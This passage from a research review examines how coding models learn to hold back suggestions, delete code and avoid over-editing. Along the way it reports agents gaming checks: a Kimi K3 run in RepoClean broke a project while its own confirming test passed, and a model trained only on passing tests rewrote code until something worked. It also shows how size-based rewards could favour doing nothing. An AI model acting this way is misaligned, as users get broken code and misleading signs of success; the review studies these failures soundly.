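Claude 4 could often find the next location but almost never predicted that no move would follow. Fine-tuning taught the small model to do both, but reinforcement learning then undid some of its restraint. The reward was 1 for the correct answer and −1 for any other, so a needless jump was penalized the same as a missed one. With reinforcement learning, accuracy rose 3.0 points where a move was needed but fell 7.8 points where it was not, so overall accuracy improves only if programmers move in more than about 72% of cases. Chen and colleagues accepted the loss because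 they judged moves to be more common in practice.

### Learning not to jump

GitHub's next project did go wrong in the way the simple prediction suggests. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a model that can send programmers to a distant part of the file, for example to update a call to a function they have just renamed. To train it, the team replayed the recorded editing sessions and turned every cursor movement into a sample. The data held far fewer "no jump" examples than jumps, and colleagues who tried the model found it suggested jumps too often.

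The team added cases where the programmer should stay on the current line, such as halfway through typing a name. After retraining, the model became more accurate both at choosing where to jump and at staying put. The pull-request model had also lacked examples of inaction, but it was too cautious. This difference fits the explanation that unfamiliar input caused that caution, since the jump model was trained on real editing sessions, which included half-typed code.

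In a user test, programmers wrote 23% more code through suggestions with the long-distance version than with the standard one, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. Duvvur and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model based on how close its predicted location was to where the programmer's cursor eventually went and penalized unnecessary or badly timed jumps. Rejections fell, and programmers wrote even more code through suggestions.

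This reward can give credit for doing nothing. If the programmer stays on the line, "no jump" was the correct prediction, and the recording shows this whether or not the editor displayed a suggestion. But programmers don't always move the cursor where they should. If a programmer forgets to update a distant function call and never moves there, the reward penalises the jump that would have helped most.

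### The price of a rejected suggestion

Cursor learns from users' reactions instead. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a reward that makes the model show a suggestion only when the user is likely enough to accept it. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a, a rejected one earns −b, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

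pa − (1 − p)b.

This is greater than zero only when

p > b/(a + b).

With Cursor's example values of 0.75 and 0.25, the threshold is 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, so rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same result. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

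The model never has to output a probability of acceptance. Policy gradient, the reinforcement learning method used to train it, needs user reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions, similar to the result of GitHub's May release.

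An older derivation gives these rewards a meaning. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare how long a programmer needs with and without a suggestion. Let W be the time to write the code unaided, V the time to read and check the suggestion, and E the time to correct it after accepting it. Without the suggestion, the programmer needs W. With it, the expected time is V + pE + (1 − p)W, so the suggestion saves time only when

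p > V/(W − E).

If the code takes 20 seconds to write, 3 seconds to check (V) and 8 seconds to correct, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. Cursor's formula gives the same result if b is the 3 seconds lost on a rejected suggestion and a is the 9 seconds saved by an accepted one. Time spent waiting for the suggestion also counts toward V.

By this reasoning, the threshold should vary between suggestions, since a long suggestion takes more time to check but may save more typing. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict the checking time, but their best model explained only 13% of its variation. They instead estimated how likely the programmer was to accept a suggestion and compared that probability with a fixed threshold.

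The designer also chooses to set the reward for showing nothing at zero. If it were v instead, the threshold would be (b + v)/(a + b). With Cursor's other values, a v of 0.1 would raise the threshold to 35%, and −0.1 would lower it to 15%. No data can settle the choice directly, because when the editor shows nothing, nobody learns whether the hidden suggestion would have helped. Any log that records only the outcomes of actions taken has the same gap. A designer can define silence as zero and measure everything else against it, but then a has to include the time the programmer would have needed alone, which nobody observes once the programmer has accepted the suggestion.

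Reading time may also be a poor measure of how disruptive an interruption is. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) examines a system for ordinary typing that also gave waiting a reward of zero. In a study of nine people, looking at a suggestion took about 10 milliseconds if it matched what the person meant to type and 50 milliseconds if it did not. These times do not apply to code editors, because checking several lines of code takes much longer than checking a word. In simulations with a user who accepts every correct suggestion, reinforcement learning did not improve typing speed over a fixed confidence threshold. Chitnis and colleagues suggest that future systems should aim for satisfaction and convenience as well as speed.

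### Filters that hide suggestions

A company can also leave the suggestion model unchanged and add a separate filter. Jackson and colleagues mention one in the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's reaction to the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

Mozannar and colleagues built a more elaborate version using two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 suggestions. One model looked at the code and the recent session to decide whether a suggestion was worth generating. A second model also looked at the suggestion itself. On past data, the filter could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. If the filter had hidden suggestions at random, that rejection rate would have been about 77.5%, since programmers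 accepted 22.5% of suggestions overall.

A filter like this also hides some suggestions that programmers want. At that setting, it would have hidden about 6% of the accepted ones. A stricter setting would have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, including about a fifth of the accepted ones. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of the suggestions it would have hidden.

Recent tests with users show the same trade-off. JetBrains, which makes several code editors, tested a filter in three programming languages, with between 157 and 278 users for each. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48%, while the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, although the falls were not statistically significant. Users never react to suggestions that the filter hides, so data collected while it is running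 is biased. To collect unbiased data for a new filter, JetBrains has to switch off the old one, which makes the editor noticeably worse for those users and so limits how much data the company can collect.

Waiting a moment before showing a suggestion can also help. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, tried three approaches in turn. Programmers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without a delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% with a delay that varied with how often they had recently accepted suggestions. The share they rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. The adaptive delay ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds while the programmer was writing code and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds during debugging.

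The same team's *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses only signs of activity, such as typing speed and pauses, and never reads the code. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and requests to the language model fell by 35%. Each study had only nine regular users and compared different periods, so some of the improvement may have come from users getting used to the tool. Timing also appeared to matter in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study in which 15 professional programmers accepted suggestions about code quality more readily after a commit than in the middle of a task.

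A filter can predict very accurately whether developers will accept a code suggestion without measuring how good the suggestion is. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on 66,239 records from 113 developers at a large technology company. It was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the company's existing filter. Developers accepted about one suggestion in ten in the test data, so a filter that always predicted rejection would have scored about 90%. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the new filter still scored 92.2%.

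The filter's most useful inputs were the editor version, which reflected the version of the suggestion model, and how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. Accepted and rejected suggestions hardly differed in length or in similarity to the surrounding code. A filter like this mostly learns who accepts suggestions and when. If it shows fewer suggestions to developers who rarely accept them, those developers get fewer chances to change their minds.

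Some requests are so unpredictable that no filter can make the suggestion right. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether models could predict the next change a chatbot user would request to a piece of code or writing. Given five guesses, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the real request in 47% of 1,136 conversations. Its success rate was 57% when the request contained no new information and 18% when it did. For example, one user wanted an email to mention that the team's Monday meeting could host a training session, which had not come up earlier in the conversation.

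Kikuta then trained a filter to show the guesses only when one of them was likely to match. The match rate rose to 62%, but users would have seen suggestions in only 28% of cases, and the filter kept only 37% of the matches. Kikuta could count the lost matches because the users had written their requests without seeing any suggestions. A live editor with a filter would not record these losses.

### What acceptance measures

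Most of these results treat acceptance as a sign that a suggestion was useful, but an acceptance rate can also rise because a model shows only obvious completions, such as a closing bracket. Reported rates may not be comparable between companies either. Chen and colleagues report an "equivalent" acceptance rate of 43.44% for Ant Group's edits, which they calculated by multiplying the real rate by 1.84, the average number of lines in an accepted suggestion. The real rate was therefore about 24%.

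Training for acceptance can also make suggestions worse. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to score correct solutions to 164 programming problems, with each solution cut off at every possible point. Once the prompt included at least the first line of a solution, the highest-scoring version for over 60 of the problems was no more than a fifth of the full length. For at least 40, it was a single token. A short piece of code is less likely to contain something the programmer doesn't want, so programmers accept it more readily even if it saves them little. The bias toward short suggestions may also partly reflect the suggestions in the training data. People who rate chatbot answers have the opposite bias, toward length, but a shorter suggestion isn't useful restraint if the programmer needs the whole function.

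Programmers also often change what they accept. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), participants accepted an average of 18.4 suggestions and modified accepted code an average of 17.7 times, but they rarely deleted a whole suggestion. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, found that between 39% and 66% of the suggested lines remained in participants' finished files, depending on the task. Mozannar and colleagues point out that rejected suggestions can be useful too, because a programmer may read one, see how to solve the problem and write a better version.

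Zed is trying measures that cover a longer period. Kunkle describes a "kept rate", which counts how many of a suggestion's characters remain once nobody has edited that part of the code for ten seconds. Zed also compares the number of errors the editor detects before and after a suggestion. The kept rate would reveal suggestions that users accept and then rewrite, but ten seconds is a short time, and code can remain because nobody checked it.

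These measures still don't cover the times when the editor showed no suggestion. A company could estimate the value of showing nothing by withholding a random few of the suggestions it was about to show and measuring how long programmers took to finish the same kind of edit without them. It could also show a random few that the filter would normally hide, much as Stripe lets some suspicious payments through. Both would briefly make the editor worse for some users, but a needless suggestion wastes only a few seconds of their time.

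## Can a model learn to delete from finished text and code?

Code editors could learn when to suggest nothing because companies had recorded people at work. Most of the text that language models learn from comes without such a recording. Published articles and finished functions don't include the sentences and lines that people wrote and then removed, so a model trained to predict the next token in them gets no examples of deletion.

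The usual way of generating text does not allow deletion either. Nearly all chatbots and coding agents use autoregressive models, which write from left to right and add one token to the end at each step. *Edit Flows* (Havasi, Karrer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as an editor that can only insert at the far right. The model can write that an earlier sentence was wrong, but it cannot remove the sentence. A coding agent can delete code by writing a patch or a command that another program carries out, but it has to learn when to do so.

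### Deletions in version histories

Unlike finished text, a project's Git history keeps the lines that people removed. In the histories of 200 popular Python and JavaScript projects, Ebrahimi and colleagues found 79,074 file changes that only deleted lines. Git history still omits any line that a programmer writes and removes between two commits. Git also stores a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so counts of deleted lines overstate how much code people remove.

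Studies of public GitHub projects disagree about whether people or agents delete more. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), agents' pull requests added 48 lines and deleted 7, while people's added 24 and deleted 8, so deletions made up roughly 13% of the changed lines for agents and 25% for people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that people's pull requests removed more code. But *Agentic Much?* (2026), which counted individual commits, found a median of 7 deleted lines when an agent had helped and 5 when a person had worked alone. The studies covered different agents and used different units, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Line counts also don't measure whether the right lines were deleted.

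The age of the deleted code may matter more. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite the company GitClear's analysis of 623 million changes, in which edits that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74% after 2023. The timing fits the spread of coding assistants but does not prove that they caused the fall.

### How to manufacture a deletion

If no record of deletions exists, a developer can create one by adding unneeded material to a finished text and training a model to remove it. The function below originally had ten lines. The comments mark three additions and would be hidden from the model.

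```python
def average_price(orders):
    orders = list(orders)        # added
    total = 0
    count = 0
    skipped = 0                  # added
    for order in orders:
        if not order.cancelled:
            total += order.price
            count += 1
    count = int(count)           # added
    if count == 0:
        return None
    return total / count
```

None of the additions changes the result. The first copies a list that the function reads only once, the second creates a variable that nothing uses, and the third converts a number to an integer when it already is one. The developer can check that the function's tests still pass, then train the model to mark each of the 13 lines "keep" or "delete". This is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the demonstration now contains three deletions. A model that keeps everything still gets 10 of the 13 lines right, so the developer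 should measure success on the added lines separately.

The training data also needs pairs in which the original function, with nothing added, is both the input and the output. Otherwise the model could learn that every function contains something to remove.

Insertion noise treats the original as perfect, a flaw that more data will not fix. If the programmer had left a useless line in the function, its label would be "keep". The model would learn to delete the lines the developer inserted but preserve the programmer's own clutter.

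### Practising on the model's own mistakes

A model can also produce the unneeded material itself. Gu, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Levenshtein Transformer*, built a model for translation and summarising that repeatedly deletes tokens, marks where tokens are missing, and fills those places.

Gu and colleagues trained the deletion step by letting the model fill gaps in an incomplete text and treating its errors as the material to remove. Suppose the correct sentence is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model receives it without "sat". It might fill the gap with "slept". An algorithm then finds the smallest set of insertions and deletions that restores the correct sentence. Those edits include deleting "slept", so the model learns to delete it there. Gu and colleagues drew the fillings at random from the model's predictions instead of always taking the most likely one, which produced more errors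 to learn from. *Beyond In-Place Corruption* (2021) describes a related model that finishes all its insertions first and then learns to delete, in a single pass, every token not in the original.

On English-to-German translation, the Levenshtein Transformer scored 27.27 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 27.17 for an ordinary left-to-right model. The Levenshtein Transformer was also faster, taking 92 milliseconds per sentence instead of 369. But it had to be trained on another model's translations to score this well, and scored only 25.20 when trained on human translations.

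Practicing on its own errors prepares a model for the mistakes it will encounter. In translation, a reference can be used to identify the wrong tokens, but a program that passes its tests with 20 needless lines has no such reference unless somebody has already cleaned it up.

### Removing lines to teach writing

Developers can also corrupt a text by removing material, which teaches the model to put it back. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) did this in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* with an algorithm called LintSeq. It deletes a random line from a finished program and runs a linter, a tool that finds errors without running the code. It then deletes any other lines that the first deletion broke.

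If LintSeq removed "count = 0" from the original ten-line function, it would also have to remove the line that adds to the count, the check for zero, the "return None" inside that check, and the final division. Five lines would remain. LintSeq repeats these deletions until the program is empty, then reverses the sequence to get a series of edits that build the program from nothing.

Training on these sequences helped small models write code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests, a model with 150 million parameters solved 12.8% of the problems on the first attempt, up from 9.1% when trained on the same programs in finished form. A model with 400 million parameters solved 13.4%, up from 11.3%.

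However, every edit in the reversed data is an insertion, so the model is not trained to delete. Leaving the sequences in their original order would be worse, because they would show working code being taken apart. *Beyond Masks* (2026) uses the same reversal for a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The training process deletes tokens, so the model generates text by inserting them.

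### Models with a delete operation

Havasi and colleagues' Edit Flows model can insert, delete or substitute a token anywhere in a text. It outputs a rate λ for each operation at each position, and the edit happens with probability hλ during a short step of length h. Each training example pairs a starting text with a target and uses blanks to line them up. If the starting text is "kitten" and the target is "smitten", a blank before the "k" lines up with "s", which is an insertion, and "k" lines up with "m", which is a substitution. A starting token that lines up with a blank in the target is a deletion.

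The starting text therefore determines what the model learns to delete. By default, Edit Flows starts from an empty text, so there is nothing to delete. Deletions come from a second set of rates, trained to run the process backwards from finished text to empty text. The model can then alternate forward and backward steps to revise its work. Another version starts from 100 random tokens and learns to delete 50 of them and replace the other 50.

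The table shows the share of short Python problems that models with 1.3 billion parameters solved on the first attempt. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of such problems.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 17.0% | 25.6% |
| Edit Flows, empty start | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Edit Flows, empty start, edits grouped near each other | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Edit Flows, 100 random tokens at the start | 9.7% | 9.4% |
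| Diffusion-type model that cannot insert or delete | 9.1% | 6.2% |

The version that practised deletion from the start did worse than the default, so these scores are no evidence that learning to delete random tokens helps a model write code. They also measure writing from scratch, not removing something redundant. More relevant to restraint, Havasi and colleagues found that a model still tended to make few edits after training on the most wasteful alignment possible, which deletes the whole starting text and inserts the whole target.

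Later models extend the idea. *Branching Flows* (2025) lets elements split or disappear and also works on continuous data. *EvoFlows* (2026) edits existing protein sequences, which is closer to revising a finished text than writing one from scratch. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) gives a diffusion language model two extra output tokens, one that deletes the token at its position and one that makes room for a new token. The model learns when to use them from an alignment between a draft and the correct text. It is trained in several stages to make the practice drafts more like those it will edit in use.

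### Backspace and reset

A model can still write from left to right and delete text if it has a backspace action. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, added one that removes the last token. A model that makes an error with probability ε at each token has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of writing n tokens without an error. At one error per 1,000 tokens, that chance is 37% for a 1,000-token text. Finished texts do not contain these errors, so ordinary training does not teach the model what to do after making one. Cundy and Ermon therefore also trained on sequences the model had generated, with an objective that penalises drifting away from the data. They report better text and arithmetic than with standard training.

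*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) uses a coarser method, a reset token that discards everything the model has written so far. The model can use the token once per answer and can still see the discarded text while writing the replacement. Because the method is designed for unsafe answers that must be replaced entirely, it does not teach a model to find a few unnecessary lines in otherwise good text.

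### Planted mistakes and plausible ones

A model that learns to remove planted material may remove little else. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) measured this with small models that write by moving a cursor, inserting tokens and deleting them. For about one token in 20, the training data included a wrong token taken from the nearby text, its immediate deletion, and then the right token. The model learned from the deletion but not from the wrong token, so that it would not learn to make the mistake.

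Diab then planted different mistakes, as if the model had just typed them, and measured the probability that it deleted them next.

| Token just typed | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 85–87% |
| A token from the nearby text, as in training | 51–53% |
| A random token | 14–19% |
| A plausible but wrong token, chosen by GPT-2 | 5% |
| The correct token | 1–4% |

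What the model deleted depended on the kind of mistakes planted in its training data. When the planted mistakes were random words, a short training run produced a model that deleted random tokens 43% of the time instead of 16%, but repeats only 15% of the time instead of 82%. When they were plausible mistakes written by GPT-2, an early language model, the model learned little about deleting either random tokens or repeats.

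A short calculation shows why a model learns little from plausible mistakes. Suppose the planted tokens are exactly as likely as real ones, given the text before them. There are about 5 planted tokens for every 100 correct ones, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. The model can then do no better than give every token a deletion probability of 5/105, or about 5%. The model trained on GPT-2's mistakes did delete 5% of correct tokens.

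This limit applies to a model that must decide using only what came before. A model that reads a finished function has more evidence. A line like "skipped = 0" looks sensible when it is written, and only the rest of the function shows that nothing uses it. Insertion noise can therefore teach more about finished code than about text in progress, as long as the added lines resemble the redundancy in real projects. Unused variables are easy to generate, but near-duplicate functions and checks for situations that can no longer occur are much harder.

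Diab also trained versions of the model to revise drafts, and these left finished text alone less often than a model that rewrites from left to right. The larger editing model returned already correct text unchanged 33% of the time on one set of sentences and 4% on another, compared with 48% and 26% for the rewriting model. Both learned from the same data, which included examples that needed no change, so having a delete operation does not in itself make a model restrained. These models have at most 300 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

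### Training on real deletions

Commits record deletions that programmers chose to make. Ebrahimi and colleagues used them to build CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the model receives a complete file and a short request to remove something. Each correct edit consists only of deletions, in at least three places. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 74%, and Qwen3-30B, the weakest, on 18%.

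Misunderstanding the request caused few of the failures. In tests on five models, adding an instruction to remove the code completely, with no workarounds, changed the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Marking the exact lines to delete helped much more, raising Opus 4.8's success rate to 97.7% on the tasks where it gave usable answers. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 80.5%, because it usually removed the marked lines but also deleted others or changed code elsewhere.

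Ebrahimi and colleagues also took their deletion examples from commits. Training on 12,821 of these examples, 0.7% of the training tokens, made a 7-billion-parameter model less likely to avoid deletions.

| Result | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete tasks solved | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Left some of the target code in place | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| Removed the target but also deleted other code | 10.6% | 16.8% |
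| SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 25.4% | 30.7% |

The trained model removed the target more often, but nearly half of the increase came from edits that also damaged something else. Its improvement on SWE-bench Verified suggests that the skill carries over to ordinary code repairs, though this result comes from a single pair of models.

### Obsolete code in whole projects

*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined manufactured deletions with real ones by taking code that programmers had once deleted from a project and putting it back into the current version. The correct answer is to remove this obsolete code again. On average, each of the 200 tasks adds 257 lines across 16 files. The researchers hid the project's history so that an agent could not look up what had changed.

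GPT-6 Astra did best, removing 76.2% of the obsolete lines in an average task, but all the tests passed afterwards in only 23% of tasks. Across all seven models, just 2.1% of failed runs deleted nothing, so unwillingness to delete was rarely the problem. Some agents removed code that the program still needed. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a method that other code called, which made one of the project's tests fail, although the test it wrote to confirm that the method was gone passed.

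Replacing the instruction to clean up obsolete code with a general request to repair the program made a large difference on a subset of 40 tasks.

| Model | Obsolete lines removed, clean-up request | Obsolete lines removed, repair request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved 15% of the tasks with the repair request, the same as before. It could remove much more of the obsolete code when asked than it did on its own. Telling an agent that it may leave a fixed bug alone has a similar effect.

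The benchmark probably makes obsolete code easier to notice than usual. Yuan and colleagues kept a task only if the reinserted code made at least one test file fail, so the agent always had a fault to trace. Most dead code survives because it breaks nothing. On the other hand, a real project seldom has 257 obsolete lines put back at once, and GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks as that number grew.

### Codebases that grow with every task

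An agent that rarely removes anything will do more harm over many tasks than over one. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements changed. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and at each stage after the first, the agent works on its own code from the previous stage.

Verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, rose over the course of the problem in 75.5% of runs. Almost all the growth came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches instead of moving the shared code into its own function.

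Agents' code had an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19 in 473 human projects. Some of that gap may come from the measure itself, since the researchers based its patterns partly on verbose code they had observed. Verbosity also rose about seven times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as it did per sampled commit in the human projects. These rates are hard to compare because a stage adds a whole feature, while a commit may change one line.

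Agents sometimes duplicate code even when they have found the original. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tracked agents over a series of tasks in one workspace. The agents found nearly all of the relevant code they had written earlier, but the rate at which they reused it fell from 83.9% to 69.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed habits to avoid. It cut verbosity by roughly a third in the three models they tested, but two of the models still produced code that deteriorated from stage to stage, and on average the models passed all the tests at slightly fewer stages. A team could instead ask an agent for a separate clean-up every few tasks, since agents delete much more when asked. A person would still have to check each deletion, because even the best model left all the tests passing in fewer than one in four RepoClean tasks.

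## Which training methods teach smaller edits?

Users have to repeat a request for small edits in every prompt, and an agent that cleans up a finished program may break it. Several teams have therefore tried to train models to edit less from the start. How well this works depends on the training method and on whether the training data include code that needs no change.

### One model trained four ways

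The most direct comparison of methods comes from Zhu and colleagues, who also built the benchmark of short functions with injected bugs. They started with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and 4,141 programs, each with one to ten injected bugs. They tested the trained models on 400 other programs, first with the types of bug used in training and then with 20 new types, such as replacing "max" with "min" or "continue" with "break".

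In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to copy the known fix. In rejection sampling, it wrote eight repairs for each program and trained on the three working ones closest to the known fix. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used the closest working repair as the preferred answer and the furthest as the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each program and received a smaller reward for a working repair the more unnecessary changes the repair contained. The last column of the table gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

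| Method | Tests passed, seen bug types | Excess, seen bug types | Tests passed, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the known fix | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

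SFT did best on familiar bugs and far worse than the other methods on new ones. The model had apparently learned to reverse a short list of changes, so more than half of its repairs failed on bugs outside it. SFT still looks restrained on the new types because the excess figures include only working repairs. Its general programming score also fell by almost half. Diab's small editing models had a similar weakness, since they mostly deleted the kinds of mistake planted in their training data.

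The other three methods all fixed about 78% of the new bugs, with differences well within the margin of error. They differed more in the size of their edits. Reinforcement learning produced about half as much excess editing as DPO on new bugs, although DPO had made smaller edits on familiar ones. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that did not lower the general programming score.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one bug in every program. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 in the untrained model to 0.024, while the pass rate hardly changed (74.5% before and 75.3% after). DPO reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but its pass rate was only 64.0%. In the original setting, reinforcement learning had 16 attempts, while rejection sampling and DPO had eight. Cutting it to eight gave a pass rate of 76.3% and an excess of 0.030, so the extra attempts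 do not explain its advantage.

Training an adapter was enough to teach the model smaller edits. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. A setting called the rank determines its size. With reinforcement learning at rank 1, the model passed 73.8% of the tests on new bug types with an excess of 0.166. At rank 64 it passed 79.7% with an excess of 0.051, about the same as full training, and its general programming score did not change. The pass rate stopped improving at rank 16, but the edits kept getting smaller at higher ranks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill, which fits their earlier finding that adding one clause to a prompt reduces over-editing.

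The trained models also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in another language. On Java bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from open-source projects, training reduced the excess from 0.114 to 0.060 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Pass rates fell by only 0.4 percentage points for both models, but they were already low before training, at 7.4% and 14.9%, so the edit sizes describe only the few bugs that these models could fix.

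### When a working fix scores below a failure

In the reinforcement learning runs, a repair that failed its tests earned −0.2. A working repair earned

r = 0.1 − E,

where E is the excess edit distance, the amount by which the model's edit exceeds the known fix.

| Attempt | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The known fix | 0 | 0.10 |
| A working repair with a little rewriting | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A working repair with more rewriting | 0.20 | −0.10 |
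| A repair that fails the tests | Not counted | −0.20 |
| A working repair that rewrites most of the function | 0.50 | −0.40 |

A working repair earns less than a failed one if its excess is above 0.3. GPT-5.4's average excess on the benchmark was 0.33, and a repair with that excess would earn −0.23.

This ordering encourages a model to risk a small edit when a safe rewrite is available. Suppose that a rewrite always works and has an excess of E, while the smallest fix works with probability p. Trying the smallest fix has an expected reward of 0.1p − 0.2(1 − p), which is higher than the rewrite's 0.1 − E when

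p > 1 − E/0.3.

If the rewrite has an excess of 0.15, the model should try the small fix whenever it is more likely than not to work. If the excess is above 0.3, the model should never rewrite, even if that means leaving the bug in place.

A user who needs a working program would usually prefer the rewrite. The ordering did no visible harm in these experiments because Zhu and colleagues had made every bug by changing a few details, so a small fix always existed. Rewarding correctness alone gave a slightly lower pass rate, 73.5%, and an excess of 0.189. A reward with this ordering could teach a model to give up on bugs whose only practical fix is a large one.

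A reward based only on edit size also did well, with a pass rate of 77.5% and an excess of 0.070. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they built the dataset, in which the correct repair is also minimal. Such a reward would be risky to use alone elsewhere. Returning the broken function unchanged involves even less change than the known fix, so its excess is negative, and a reward of −E for every attempt would favour doing nothing. The trained model did not learn to do this, perhaps because failed repairs were still penalised.

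### Keeping every working fix ahead of every failure

*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a gentler reward. A failed repair scored 0, and a working one scored 1 minus a small penalty based on how its size compared with other working repairs of the same program. In the settings used for the Python result, the penalty was at most 0.05, so even the largest working repair scored at least 0.95. The penalty applied only to programs the model fixed in at least 80% of its attempts.

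The reward compares the model's attempts only with one another and with the broken program, so a developer could use it without a known fix, wherever tests exist. The differences in reward between attempts are tiny, but the training method divides them by the spread of rewards within the group. When every attempt works, that spread is small, so a gap of 0.01 can have a strong effect.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A "small fix" passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

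| Training | Python, passed | Python, small fix | Verilog, passed | Verilog, small fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for passing tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with the size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The second row is good evidence that reinforcement learning on tests alone can cause over-editing, at least in short programs that a model can rewrite in full. A reward for passing tests does not directly favour extra lines, but the edits grew steadily during training, and on Verilog the model almost stopped making small fixes. Ke and colleagues suggest that it learned to rewrite large parts of a program until something worked, without locating the fault.

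The last figure in the table probably overstates how well the method works, because the Verilog test programs came from the same collection as the training programs and a language model had injected the bugs in both. The 80% threshold seems to matter less than Ke and colleagues suggest. Applying the penalty to every program gave a Python pass rate of 90.7% and a small-fix rate of 81.7%, almost the same as with the threshold. Raising the maximum penalty to 0.25 lowered the two rates more, to 88.8% and 77.9%.

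*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaPatcher, which trains one model to mark the lines that contain the bug and then another to repair them. A final preference stage favours correct repairs with few changes over worse, larger ones. This stage contributed very little. Removing it lowered the share of lines preserved from 57.2% to 56.8% and raised accuracy from 32.0% to 32.1%. Marking the bug helped much more. GPT-4o kept 27.4% of the lines and fixed 62.8% of the programs by itself, but kept 48.7% and fixed 67.6% when a smaller trained model marked the suspect lines. Some over-editing may therefore come from not knowing where the fault is.

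*PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) changes ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead. A fixed program consists mostly of code copied from the broken one, and the method gives those copied tokens twice the weight in training. It also trains on the prompts, not only the answers, and orders examples by the size of the change. On Defects4J, this raised the success rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 5.8% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 143 characters to 81. The same method without the extra weight gave 8.3% and 111 characters. Quadrupling the weight gave about the same results as adding none (8.2% and 107 characters), probably because the model learned to copy and learned less about what to change.

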